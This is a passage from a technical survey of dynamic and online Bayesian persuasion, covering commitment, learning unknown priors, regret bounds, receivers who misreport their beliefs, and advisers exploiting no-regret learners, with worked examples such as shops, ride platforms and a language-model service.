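The left condition requires the designer to keep its promise, and the right one is the obedience constraint. Both involve only the current round and the next promise, so an algorithm can work backwards from the last round, as it would with myopic receivers. It runs in polynomial time and gives the designer at least the optimal payoff, but the receiver may be able to gain a small amount $\epsilon$ by disobeying. So with a fixed number of rounds, the problem becomes easier when the designer can choose from more schemes.

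*Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) removes the remaining incentive to disobey, but the resulting payoff is slightly below the optimum. Its model also lets the receiver have private information and the designer take actions. Both sides must learn at the end of each round what was hidden during it, or the problem becomes intractable again.

Memory matters less when actions don't affect later rounds. In *Learning to Design Information*, the best dynamic scheme is never worse than repeating the best one-round scheme and is sometimes better. As long as the receiver obeys, the dynamic scheme's recommendations don't have to depend on earlier rounds.

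All of this relies heavily on commitment. Once a driver has reached the airport, the platform would rather tell him nothing, but he goes there only because he trusts it to inform him. Bernasconi and colleagues also assume that the designer stops advising after a single refusal. A person who can consult another AI has a higher $\hat V$, so the designer has to promise her more.

### Learning the process while persuading

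In Wu and colleagues' model, the designer knows what its myopic receivers want. It doesn't know how likely each state is (the receivers do), how one situation leads to another, or what its own rewards will be. It learns over $T$ episodes of $H$ rounds each.

The algorithm estimates payoffs optimistically, adding a bonus to the estimated value of combinations it has rarely tried, as the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm does. It treats obedience pessimistically, using only schemes that receivers would obey under every prior consistent with the data so far.

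Suppose the boat agency cares only about today and estimates the chance of good weather at 0.30, give or take 0.03. It has to plan for 0.27, so it can recommend sailing on only 37% of bad days instead of 43%, and it rents out the boat 56% of the time instead of 60%. Without this margin, every customer might refuse the scheme. After $t$ episodes the margin is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, so the total regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt T$.

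This regret is also proportional to $H^2/(p_0 D)$, assuming that each action is, with probability at least $p_0$, better for the receiver than any other by at least $D$. Some such condition is necessary because, if an action is best for the receiver only at one exact posterior, a designer with an estimated prior will keep missing that posterior, and regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Persuasion Processes*, drop the assumption that the designer knows what receivers want. The designer must then sometimes give advice that receivers would do better to refuse. If it sees only the payoffs of the actions receivers take, then over $T$ episodes it can keep its regret to order $T^{\alpha}$ and the receivers' total loss from obeying to order $T^{1-\alpha/2}$, for any $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm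 can improve on this trade-off. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, the designer could keep its own regret to 1,000 while receivers lose about 32,000, or both could lose 10,000. The average loss per receiver vanishes in the long run, but early receivers can still lose by obeying.

### What receivers know about the past

In the models so far, the prior in each situation is fixed. Iyer, Xu and Zu (2023), in *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs*, let the hidden state itself depend on the previous state and action. A receiver's prior then depends on what she knows about the past. They compare three cases:

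- **Full history.** The receiver knows every earlier state and action, so her prior follows from the last round.
- **No history.** She knows only how often each state occurs in the long run, which itself depends on the designer's scheme.
- **Delayed history.** She knows everything except the last $\ell$ rounds.

The designer's best payoff is lowest when receivers see the full history, never falls as the delay before they see it gets longer, and is highest when they see no history. A scheme that persuades well-informed receivers also works on less informed ones, because the designer can always tell them what they don't know.

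One example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose customers are in either the north or the south of a town, and each new driver wants to go where the customers are. The platform wants every driver to go north. The customers switch sides with probability 0.8 after a driver goes north and 0.2 after a driver goes south.

If drivers know nothing about the past, the platform can send all of them north. The customers are then in the north half the time, so a driver has no reason to refuse. With full history, a driver's prior that the customers are in the north is either 0.8 or 0.2. At 0.8 she goes north without further information, and at 0.2 the platform can use the prosecutor's method to persuade her with probability 0.4. Under this scheme, the higher prior occurs in a fifth of rounds, so the share of drivers who go north is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.52$.

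A delay of one round falls between these cases, and the platform's payoff then depends on how much history it uses itself.

| What drivers know | Past rounds the platform uses | Share of drivers going north |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 0.520 |
| Everything except the last round | 0 | 0.576 |
| Everything except the last round | 1 | 0.772 |
| Everything except the last round | 2 | 0.799 |
| Everything except the last round | 4 | 0.811 |
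| Nothing | 0 | 1.000 |

With full history or none, the platform can find the best scheme by solving a linear program of moderate size. With a delay, drivers' beliefs depend on how the platform used even older rounds, so each extra round the platform considers gives it a reason to consider one more. Iyer and colleagues leave open whether any scheme with a finite memory is optimal. Even with a fixed memory, the problem is nonlinear, and its size grows exponentially with the delay and the memory.

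Long delays are easier to handle approximately, because old information becomes less useful. If the platform sends nearly everyone north and drivers' information is ten rounds late, their priors stay within about 0.002 of one half. The platform can then ignore the history and lose little by using a slightly more informative scheme that works for every prior in that range.

Sometimes history makes no difference. Suppose the best scheme for receivers without history leads to posteriors of 0 and 0.5, as the prosecutor's does. If a fully informed receiver's prior always stays between those values, the designer can split it into the same two posteriors and lose nothing. This isn't possible in the town, where the only posterior is 0.5 and the priors are 0.2 and 0.8.

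Someone who uses an AI every week and sees the results is closest to the full-history case, where the designer has the least influence. But each receiver in Iyer and colleagues' model acts only once. *A Fast Algorithm for k-Memory Messaging Scheme Design in Dynamic Environments* (Fan and Shen, 2024) studies a single far-sighted receiver who can work out the last state from her own payoff. If the designer's scheme uses only the last $k$ rounds, the receiver needs to remember only those rounds. The paper's algorithm is much faster than a commercial solver and finds schemes that perform about as well, but it doesn't guarantee the best one.

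### Adding the AI's training data and its aims

None of these models includes an AI whose developers retrain it on the results of its own advice. The designer in Wu and colleagues' model does update its estimates, but it sees the state in every round whatever the receiver does. By contrast, a hospital that stops treating a group no longer sees who in that group would have benefited from treatment.

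In principle, the AI's training data could be part of the situation. Each recommendation would then change the data, and the transition to the next situation would include retraining, with the effects studied as performative prediction. But the number of possible situations would be very large. If 100 patients each get one of three treatments and either benefit or don't, there are about 97 million possible combinations of totals. The patients would also have to know how each combination would change the AI's advice.

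The models also take the designer's objective as given. If the designer commits to an announced scheme, the receiver doesn't need to know that objective, because the obedience constraint contains only her own payoffs and the scheme. Without an announced scheme, she has to guess how the AI gives advice based on what its objective might be. Like the investor in Morris's model, she would revise that guess after every recommendation and outcome, so the models would also have to include her opinion of the AI in the situation.

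## A designer who must learn what the receiver believes

A designer must know what a receiver already believes to predict which recommendations she will follow, even when she trusts the announced scheme. A designer who doesn't know these beliefs can learn them over many rounds. Computer scientists call this problem online Bayesian persuasion, where "online" means that the designer makes decisions one after another as information comes in. In the models below, a company is usually both designer and adviser, and its customer is the receiver.

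### When the designer's estimate is slightly wrong

Suppose a shop recommends products. A buyer gains 1 from a product that suits her and loses 1 from one that doesn't, so she buys if the probability that it suits her is at least one half. The shop can tell which products suit her, and it earns 1 per sale. It recommends every suitable product and a fraction $q$ of the unsuitable ones. If her prior probability that a product suits her is $p$, she follows the recommendation as long as

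$$q \le \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $p = 0.3$ the limit is 3/7, and the shop sells 60% of its products, which matches the prosecutor's conviction rate.

Sales drop to zero just above the limit, as the prosecutor's convictions did when the judge's prior was 0.29 instead of 0.30. At a prior of 0.29, the limit is 0.408, and a shop using that rate would still sell 58% of its products.

The designer can fix this by giving up a little payoff so that the receiver strictly prefers to obey, which is called robustification. The boat agency did this when it planned for a lower chance of good weather. If $p$ could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.31, the shop should lower $q$ to 0.408. If $p$ turns out to be 0.30, it sells 58.6% instead of 60%, and the buyer's posterior after a recommendation is 0.512 instead of 0.5. In general, a shop with an estimate $\hat p$ that may be off by $\varepsilon$ loses $\varepsilon/(1-\hat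 p+\varepsilon)$ per round when the estimate is correct, which is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$.

Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, extend this to any number of states and actions. For each recommended action $a$, let $\mu_a$ be the posterior under the original scheme and $\eta_a$ a belief well inside the range where $a$ is the receiver's best choice. The designer moves each posterior a small step inwards, to

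$$\xi_a = (1-\delta)\,\mu_a + \delta\,\eta_a.$$

The new posteriors may no longer average to the prior, so the designer occasionally reveals the state to restore the average. The shop does this when it stops recommending some of the unsuitable products. Zu and colleagues prove that the loss is at most $4\varepsilon/(p_0^2D)$, where $p_0$ is the smallest probability of any state and $D$ is the distance from $\eta_a$ to the edge of its range. This bound shrinks in proportion to the error, but it can be very loose. For the shop it exceeds 1, the most the shop could earn in a round, while the actual loss is 0.014.

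### Finding the limit by halving the range

The shop could estimate $p$ by counting how many products suit its buyers. If the buyers already know $p$, the shop can learn it faster by watching what they do. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Lin and Li, 2025) studies this case with a new buyer in every round. Its method also works for a designer who never sees the state, such as a drug company that designs a trial without knowing whether the drug works.

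They measure success by regret. If $U^*$ is the best one-round payoff for a designer who knows the prior, and $u_t$ is the actual payoff in round $t$, regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Reg}(T) = T\,U^* - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t.$$

For the shop, $U^*$ is 0.6. Suppose the shop knows only that $p$ is below one half, so the limit is somewhere between 0 and 1. It tries the midpoint, waits until it has made a recommendation, and sees whether the buyer follows it. Each observation rules out half of the remaining range.

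| Test | Rate $q$ | Buyer's answer | Remaining range for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Refuses | 0 to 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | Buys | 0.250 to 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.375 | Buys | 0.375 to 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.438 | Refuses | 0.375 to 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.406 | Buys | 0.406 to 0.438 |
| 6 | 0.422 | Buys | 0.422 to 0.438 |
| 7 | 0.430 | Refuses | 0.422 to 0.430 |

After seven tests the shop knows that $p$ is between 0.297 and 0.301, and after 20 it knows the limit to within a millionth. From then on it uses the lower end of the range. Over a million rounds its total regret is about eight sales, mostly from the seven refusals among the 20 tests. With counting, regret would be of order $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000 sales if we ignore constants.

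With more than two states, the designer compares them in pairs. It sends one signal only in the two states being compared, and the receiver's response shows whether the ratio of the probabilities the receiver assigns to them is above or below some value. Lin and Li prove that regret is then of order $\log T$.

When the receiver has only two actions, the designer can do even better, because a refused test loses the shop a whole sale while an accepted one loses only the shortfall from the best rate. The shop should therefore raise the rate from below in small steps until someone refuses, then start again from the last accepted rate with much smaller steps. Each stage has one refusal, about five stages are enough for a million rounds, and regret is of order $\log\log T$. No scheme with two signals can improve on this order, because the problem contains a well-known pricing problem in which a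 seller posts prices to buyers who share an unknown valuation. A false-recommendation rate works like a price, since a higher one earns more if the buyer accepts and nothing if she refuses. Whether extra signals would help is an open question.

These methods rely on buyers who refuse bad advice. If buyers followed every recommendation out of habit, the search would push $q$ up to 1, and each buyer would lose 0.4 on average.

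### Other things a designer may not know

In *Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues assume that both sides know the prior but the designer doesn't know the receiver's payoffs. In each round an adversary picks the receiver's type from a finite list. They compare the designer's total payoff with what the best single scheme, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

Suppose some of the shop's buyers are more cautious and buy only when their posterior is at least 3/4. With $q = 3/7$, the shop sells to 60% of the less cautious buyers and none of the cautious ones. With $q = 1/7$, it sells to 40% of all buyers. The higher $q$ is better if more than two thirds of buyers are less cautious, and the shop can learn over time whether they are.

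Castiglioni and colleagues show that the designer only needs to consider a finite list of schemes, which it can compare with a standard learning algorithm. But the list can grow exponentially with the number of states. They prove that no algorithm with a reasonable running time per round can make average regret vanish, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Without the limit on running time, regret is of order $\sqrt T$ if the designer learns each receiver's type afterwards and $T^{4/5}$ if it sees only her action. Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion*, reduce the $T^{4/5}$ to $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this lowers regret from about 63,000 to 1,000. They also avoid the running-time problem by having receivers report their types.

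In Zu and colleagues' model, neither side knows how often each state occurs, so the designer can't learn this from the receiver's choices. It has to count states, as a video platform might when it reviews a new channel's videos. It also wants its recommendations to be worth following in every round, because users can check later whether the advice was good. Like the designer in Wu and colleagues' model, it therefore uses only schemes that receivers would obey under every distribution that fits the data so far.

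This caution loses the shop sales at first. If its settings keep the chance of any unacceptable advice in a million rounds below 0.1%, the shop would reveal everything for about 1,700 rounds, because until then it couldn't rule out that almost no product suits its buyers. After 10,000 rounds, it would still allow for any $p$ from about 0.18 to 0.42 and would sell only 45% of its products. Regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. Zu and colleagues prove that it can't be lower than order $\sqrt T$, even if the designer may give unacceptable advice much more often.

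When the receiver makes several decisions in a row, a designer who doesn't know the odds can't guarantee good advice in every round. *Learning to Persuade in the Dark* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a navigation app that guides a driver through changing traffic. The shop can always give safe advice by revealing whether a product is suitable, but the app has no equivalent, because the right road now depends on how likely traffic is further on. The paper therefore also counts the driver's regret from following the advice.

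If the app later gets traffic data for every road, the designer's and the drivers' regrets are both of order $\sqrt T$. If it gets data only for the roads drivers took, the data can't be used to work out whether a driver would have done better to disobey, so the app has to send drivers down every road for a while. The designer then faces the same trade-off that Bacchiocchi and colleagues found in Markov persuasion processes, where lowering the designer's regret raises the receivers' regret.

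| Source | What the designer doesn't know | What it learns from | Order of its regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castiglioni and colleagues | Receiver's payoffs | Types, or actions only | $T^{1/2}$, or $T^{4/5}$ |
| Bernasconi and colleagues (2023) | Receiver's payoffs | Actions only | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Zu and colleagues | Probabilities of states | States | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ |
| *Learning to Persuade in the Dark* | Probabilities of events | All events, or only those reached | $T^{1/2}$, or $T^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ from 1/2 to 1 |
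| Lin and Li | Prior that receivers know | Actions | $\log T$, or $\log\log T$ with two actions |
| *Learning to Design Information* | Belief of one returning receiver | Actions | $\log^2 T$ |

*Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) assumes the designer knows neither the prior nor the receiver's payoffs. The fastest rates in the table all depend on a receiver who already has a settled belief, which the designer can infer from her choices.

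### A user who lies to get better advice

A returning customer has a reason to hide what she believes. *Learning to Design Information* studies a single long-lived receiver. In its example, a company sells access to a language model and charges for each token, a small unit of text. The company has an internal estimate of whether a request will succeed and tells the user to proceed or stop. It earns money whenever she proceeds. Her belief about how often requests succeed may be wrong, so the company can't learn it by counting successes.

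Suppose the payoffs are the same as the shop's, 30% of requests succeed, and the user believes this. The company tests a false-recommendation rate of 0.25. When the user hears "proceed", her probability of success is 0.63, and she would gain 0.26 on average by following the advice. If she refuses, and later accepts every lower rate, the company will conclude that her limit is about 0.25. Its advice will then be worth at least 0.125 to her in every later round, compared with nothing if the company knew her true limit of 3/7. With a discount factor of 0.9, these later gains add up to about 1.1, which is more than the 0.26 she loses by refusing, so she should misrepresent her limit.

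The company can prevent this by reacting slowly. It records her answer the first time it recommends proceeding at the tested rate, keeps that rate for another $m$ rounds, and only then moves to the next test. Even perfect advice would be worth only 0.3 per round to her, so a lie can gain her at most

$$\frac{0.3\,\gamma^{m+1}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is her discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $m = 23$, this is 0.24, less than the 0.26 she would give up. The company has to ignore what she does during the wait, since otherwise a lie near the end would pay off almost immediately.

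The receiver may still lie by refusing an acceptable rate if it is so close to her limit that she loses almost nothing by doing so, but then the lie hardly affects the estimate. With a wait of 100 rounds, this lie can benefit her only if the rate is within about 0.00006 of her limit.

The company needs on the order of $\log T$ tests to locate the limit to within $1/T$, and it must wait on the order of $\log T/(1-\gamma)$ rounds after each one. Regret is therefore of order $\log^2T/(1-\gamma)$. Over a million rounds with $\gamma = 0.9$, the company runs 20 tests and waits about 140 rounds after each. It loses roughly 620 sales, compared with the shop's eight, mainly because the user keeps refusing during the waits. In this example, it could reduce the loss by returning to a previously accepted rate during every wait, as long as it did so whether she had just accepted or refused.

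### Two benchmarks and two repairs

So far regret has meant the shortfall from the static benchmark, which is the best one-round payoff repeated $T$ times. The dynamic benchmark is the most that a designer who knew the receiver's belief could earn over all $T$ rounds, including by rewarding obedience now with better information later. For the language-model company the two benchmarks are equal, because the user has only two actions and the company can't use future information to persuade her to accept a loss.

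With three actions they can differ. Suppose 20% of requests call for a full analysis and 30% for a short answer, and the model can't help with the other 50%. The user gains 1 if she chooses the right option, which is to stop when the model can't help. The company earns 1 from a full analysis, 1/2 from a short answer and nothing if she stops. These payoffs and probabilities come from an example in *Learning to Design Information*.

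| Policy for two rounds, $\gamma = 1$ | Company, round 1 | Company, round 2 | Company, average | User, round 1 | User, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best one-round scheme, repeated | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best two-round scheme | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Under the better scheme, the company recommends a full analysis every time in the first round, which is usually bad advice. It makes up for this in the second round with much better advice, which she gets only if she obeyed in the first. Over 20 rounds with $\gamma = 0.7$, the company alternates between taking advantage of her and compensating her, and averages about 0.728. If $\gamma$ is below one half, the company can't beat the static benchmark of 0.7.

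Once the company has an estimate of the user's belief, the two benchmarks need different repairs. For the static benchmark, the company makes the best one-round scheme robust to errors in the estimate, then uses that scheme in every later round. This repair strengthens each recommendation, but it can lower the payoff the user expects before she hears one. In the two-round scheme, her expected second-round payoff is her reward for obeying in the first round. She gets 0.2 in the first round and 0.8 in the second if she obeys, or 0.5 in each if she refuses, so she is indifferent. If the repair reduced the 0.8 to 0.79, she would refuse in the first round.

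For the dynamic benchmark, the designer therefore mixes some full disclosure into each round's repaired scheme, so that the receiver's average payoff never falls. With this change, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the estimated belief lowers the designer's payoff by an amount of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ per round instead of $\varepsilon$. To keep the total loss small, the designer has to estimate the belief to within about $1/T^2$ instead of $1/T$. Because each test halves the range, the extra precision only doubles the number of tests and roughly doubles the waits, so regret is still of order $\log^2T$.

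### Why a patient user can't be outwaited

If the user doesn't discount the future at all, no wait is long enough. *Learning to Design Information* proves that for any algorithm there is a belief for which regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is only about half a sale, but at $\gamma = 1$ it is 62,500 sales over a million rounds.

The proof again treats the false-recommendation rate as a price. A user can act as if she held any belief, and each pretended belief gets her a certain average quality of advice over the whole relationship. The company's algorithm is therefore in effect a menu from which she picks the option that suits her best. A seller who offers everyone the same menu can't charge each buyer her full valuation, because a buyer with a high valuation can pick an option meant for buyers with lower ones. Similarly, a user who would tolerate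 many false recommendations can get the advice meant for someone who tolerates few.

A more patient user therefore helps a company that already knows her belief, because later information is a stronger reward for her, but hurts a company that has to learn it. These results hold only if the company is patient too. The case where it also discounts the future remains open.

### Related requests and changing beliefs

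The search assumes that the user starts every round with the same belief, which requires the states to be independent. Suppose instead that each request turns out like the last one with probability 0.8, and otherwise succeeds with probability 0.3. If the user hears "proceed" at a rate of 0.25 and learns nothing more, her belief at the start of the next round is 0.57. She would then proceed even if the company recommended it every time, so the company would conclude that her limit is at least 1. If she had heard "stop", her limit would be about 0.06. A company that knew how requests were related could correct for this. However, the calculation of the dynamic benchmark also assumes independence, and the best scheme can ignore earlier rounds while the user obeys only because of that assumption.

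The user's belief also has to stay fixed for the whole relationship. The authors treat it as the end point of earlier learning, possibly from a wrong model of the world. But someone who uses a language model sees how her requests turn out. Suppose her belief of 0.3 carries the weight of ten past requests and the true success rate is 20%. After 40 more results, eight of them successes, her belief is

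$$\frac{3+8}{10+40} = 0.22,$$

and her limit has fallen from 0.43 to 0.28. A company that had settled on a rate just below 3/7 would make no more sales, because the algorithm never tests again once the search is over. If half of all requests succeeded, her belief would rise to 0.46 and her limit to 0.85. She would still follow the advice, but the company would earn less than it could.

The waits that protect the company from lies also give the user more time to learn. If she sends one request a day for two years, there are $T = 730$ rounds. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and a precision of $1/T$, the company needs about ten tests with waits of about 70 rounds each, so the search would take about two years.

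## A receiver that learns from the record instead of trusting a commitment

A receiver, whether a person or an AI, that can see how past recommendations turned out can work out what a new one means, even if nobody has announced a scheme. In most of the models below, one party is again both designer and adviser, but nothing binds it to a scheme, so the receiver has to infer what each signal means from earlier rounds.

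### When a public record can replace commitment

*Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) studies an online seller who meets a new customer every round. One product in three is good. A customer gains 1 by buying a good product and loses 1 by buying a bad one, and the seller earns 1 per sale. With commitment, he would use the prosecutor's method by recommending every good product and half of the bad ones, and he would sell two thirds of his stock. In a single round without commitment, he would sell nothing.

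Now suppose customers leave accurate reviews and everyone can see the full history. Customers can punish a lie by ignoring the seller for a while. If he loses one sale as a result, that cancels his gain from lying, so he may as well tell the truth and sell only his good products, which are a third of the total.

The seller can't earn more by lying about half of the bad products. He will lie about only half of them if he is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so each lie must still lose him one full sale later. If he is patient, this takes three rounds of being ignored per lie. He lies in one out of every three rounds in which customers trust him, so they would end up ignoring him half the time, and his average would again be one third. Best and Quigley prove that a patient adviser can match the commitment payoff only if feedback is accurate and the best scheme doesn't randomize.

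Inaccurate reviews reduce the seller's earnings, because customers then sometimes punish an honest seller. If each review is right with probability $r$, he earns $(2r-1)/(3r)$ per round, which is 0.30 at $r = 0.9$ and 0.22 at $r = 0.75$.

Best and Quigley propose two remedies. In the first, the seller tosses a coin before each sale and looks at it under a cup. The customer sees the coin only after deciding whether to buy. The seller recommends bad products only when the coin lands heads. Customers can check this afterwards, so they need to punish only the lies he tells on tails. With accurate reviews, he sells two thirds of his stock.

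In the second, a website replaces the full history with a rating of good or bad. A good rating lasts for many reviews, and then the site counts the bad ones. If there are too many, the rating turns bad for a fixed time and customers ignore the seller. Near the end of a good phase, a seller who is well under the limit on bad reviews will recommend everything. But customers don't know when the next count is due, so they can judge his advice only by its average quality. This brings the seller's payoff arbitrarily close to the commitment payoff, even when reviews are inaccurate.

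A 2002 US rule required brokerages to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations then fell from 60% to 42% of the total, and prices responded more strongly to them. Best and Quigley consider this broadly consistent with their model, although the rule followed a stock market crash, which could have made brokers more cautious anyway.

A returning customer may not need reviews. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) shows that she can restrain a seller by counting his messages. With the same numbers, she would accept "buy" for only 200 of every 300 products. The seller earns the same from any sale, so he loses nothing by including all 100 good products among the 200, and he gets the commitment payoff. If bad products had a higher profit margin, he would fill the quota with those first. The result allows small departures from optimal play, because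 near the end of each block of 300 the customer sometimes has to act against the message to keep to the quota. Earlier work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos used a stricter definition of equilibrium and found that repetition could not replace commitment in this way.

Reputation can also help the seller. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) describes a standard result in which customers think the seller might be a type that always follows the best committed scheme. If they can see past messages and states, a patient seller is assured of at least the commitment payoff.

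### Losing trust despite keeping a promise

A record can also mislead. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025) assumes that the seller does commit, but that customers suspect his recommendations are uninformative. Suppose 30% of products are good and the seller uses the prosecutor's scheme, which recommends 60% of all products. Customers compare this scheme with one that recommends 60% of products at random.

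Half of the recommended products turn out bad. A product is both recommended and bad with probability 0.3 under the announced scheme and $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ under the random one, so each bad purchase multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of the random scheme by 1.4. Each good purchase multiplies it by 0.6. Once the ratio passes a threshold, customers stop buying and learn nothing more about quality. Recommendations alone can't restore their trust, because both schemes recommend equally often. *The Confidence Game* (2026) notes that most reputation models avoid this problem by letting the receiver learn about the adviser no matter what the receiver does.

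The ratio averages 1 over all possible histories, which limits how often it can pass a threshold. If customers switch as soon as it exceeds 1, there is at least a 71% chance that they eventually switch, and a patient seller using the prosecutor's scheme earns at most 0.17 per round. He would earn 0.3 by being fully honest, since customers would then never switch. With a threshold of 2, the chance of switching is between 36% and 50%, and the prosecutor's scheme is still better for him than full honesty.

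### Regret and swap regret

Best and Quigley's customers know the seller's motives and can predict his strategy. A simpler receiver tries actions and repeats those that have worked well. The following example, adapted from Lin and Chen (2024), *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, shows two ways to measure how well this receiver learns.

Every day an investor gets signal 1 or signal 2 from an adviser, then sells, buys or holds. The market is equally likely to fall or rise.

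| Action | Investor, if market falls | Investor, if market rises | Adviser, if market falls | Adviser, if market rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

(Lin and Chen print −2 for the adviser when the investor buys and the market falls, but their calculation requires 0.) Suppose this is her record after 10,000 days:

| Signal | Her action | Days market fell | Days market rose | Her payoff | Most she could have earned with one action on those days |
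|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sell | 2,500 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Hold | 0 | 2,250 | 0 | 2,250, by buying |
| 2 | Buy | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

Regret compares her total payoff with that of the best fixed rule for responding to each signal. Falls and rises were equally common after each signal, so no such rule would have earned more than 0, and her regret is 0. Swap regret also lets the rule depend on what she did. If she had bought on every day when she got signal 1 and held, she would have earned 2,250 more, so that is her swap regret. In symbols,

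$$\text{Reg} = \max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[v(d(s_t),\omega_t) - v(a_t,\omega_t)\bigr], \qquad \text{SReg} = \max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[v(d(s_t,a_t),\omega_t) - v(a_t,\omega_t)\bigr],$$

where $v$ is her payoff, $s_t$ the signal, $a_t$ her action and $\omega_t$ the state. A learning algorithm is no-regret or no-swap-regret if the corresponding total grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, whatever the adviser does. Known algorithms achieve totals of order $\sqrt T$ for both.

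### From a learning receiver to a slightly careless one

Suppose the adviser uses the same scheme in every round. Lin and Chen average the receiver's behavior over all rounds and treat the result as a single strategy. This strategy earns her $\delta = \text{Reg}/T$ less per round than the best response to the scheme. The adviser can therefore plan as if for a single round with a receiver whose mistakes lower her average payoff by at most $\delta$.

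The shop that recommends products, 30% of which suit the buyer, shows how much this matters. If following its recommendations gains her $g$ per round on average, the shop sells $0.6-g$ when she always obeys. But she can refuse a share $\delta/g$ of the recommendations without losing more than $\delta$. In the worst case, the shop sells

$$(0.6-g)\Bigl(1-\frac{\delta}{g}\Bigr),$$

which is highest at $g = \sqrt{0.6\,\delta}$. If her regret is 100 over 10,000 rounds, $\delta$ is 0.01, and the shop can count on selling about 45.5% of its products instead of 60%. The loss is $2\sqrt{0.6\,\delta}-\delta$, so it is roughly proportional to the square root of $\delta$.

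Lin and Chen prove that this holds generally. If $U^*$ is the adviser's best payoff with commitment, then

- against a no-regret receiver, the adviser can secure $U^*$ minus a term of order $\sqrt{\text{Reg}/T}$, and
- against a no-swap-regret receiver, the adviser can get no more than $U^*$ plus a term of order $\text{SReg}/T$.

With regret and swap regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, these terms scale as 0.1 and 0.01. The upper limit holds even if the adviser knows the receiver's algorithm and changes the scheme every round. To prove it, Lin and Chen treat the signal and the receiver's action as one combined signal. Low swap regret then means that the obedience constraint almost holds, as in Ramalingam and colleagues' argument. Every sale beyond 60% loses the buyer 1, so the shop can sell at most 61%.

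The adviser can come close to the commitment payoff just by sticking to one scheme. Best and Quigley's seller couldn't do this with a full public history, because his customers would recognize the rounds in which he had a reason to lie. A learning receiver judges by averages, like the customers who see only a rating. The upper limit holds only if the receiver has no private information. In auctions, where bidders know their own valuations, a seller can sometimes exploit even a no-swap-regret buyer.

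### How an adviser exploits ordinary no-regret learning

The investor's adviser earned 4,500 over the 10,000 days, or 0.45 per day. With commitment he could not have earned anything, because he gains only if she holds when the market is more likely to rise than fall, and in that case she would rather buy.

He did it by changing what the signals meant. For the first 5,000 days, he sent signal 1 before every fall and signal 2 before every rise. Many common algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, nearly always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far after the current signal, so she learned to sell after signal 1 and buy after signal 2.

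Then he swapped the signals. Selling after signal 1 had earned her 250, and the next 250 rises erased that gain. Buying was now the right response, but by her record it would have lost 2,500 in the first half, and making up that loss took the entire second half. So she held for 2,250 days while the market rose, and he earned 2 on each of those days. After signal 2 she kept buying, because the gains from the first half still outweighed the new losses.

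This requires at least three actions. With two, a receiver who has little regret after each signal also has little swap regret. *Non-Bayesian Information Design* (Lin, 2026) uses a two-action example to convey the idea. A professor recommends students to a recruiter, and 20% of them are suitable. Honest letters get 20% of students hired, while the best committed scheme gets 40%. Suppose he writes honestly about 3,000 students, of whom 600 are hired, and then recommends everyone. The recruiter now loses 0.6 per hire on average, so her accumulated gain of 600 lasts for 1,000 more students. In total she hires 1,600 of 4,000 students, or 40%, so the professor does as well as with commitment but no better.

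### Learning without a common prior

Lin and Chen's adviser knows how often each state occurs. In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) drop this assumption and allow any sequence of states. In their example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. The company forecasts the drug's quality from earlier drugs, then designs the trial that would be best for itself if the regulator shared this forecast and responded almost optimally. If a third of past drugs were good, the company would design a trial that a bad drug passes slightly less than half the time.

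Here the company commits to a plan for the whole sequence. The plan can depend on how earlier drugs turned out but not on what the regulator decided, so she can't get better trials by refusing approval, unlike the language-model user who hid her limit to get better advice.

Ordinary regret is too weak a requirement if the regulator has private information. A regulator who secretly knows each drug's quality could use that knowledge after one kind of trial, ignore it after another, and still do as well as any fixed rule. The company's early choices could then turn her against it permanently. Camara and colleagues use a condition called counterfactual internal regret, which requires her to use her information consistently. They identify that information from how she would have behaved under other plans.

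If this kind of regret vanishes and the regulator knows no more than the company, the company eventually does as well per round as it would have with the single trial that was best in hindsight. But the guarantee improves slowly. With two levels of quality and the best choice of settings, the bound shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/24}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so reducing it to a tenth takes $10^{24}$ times as many drugs. The model also assumes that both sides eventually learn the quality of every drug, even rejected ones, so the selective labels problem doesn't arise.

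### Language models as receivers

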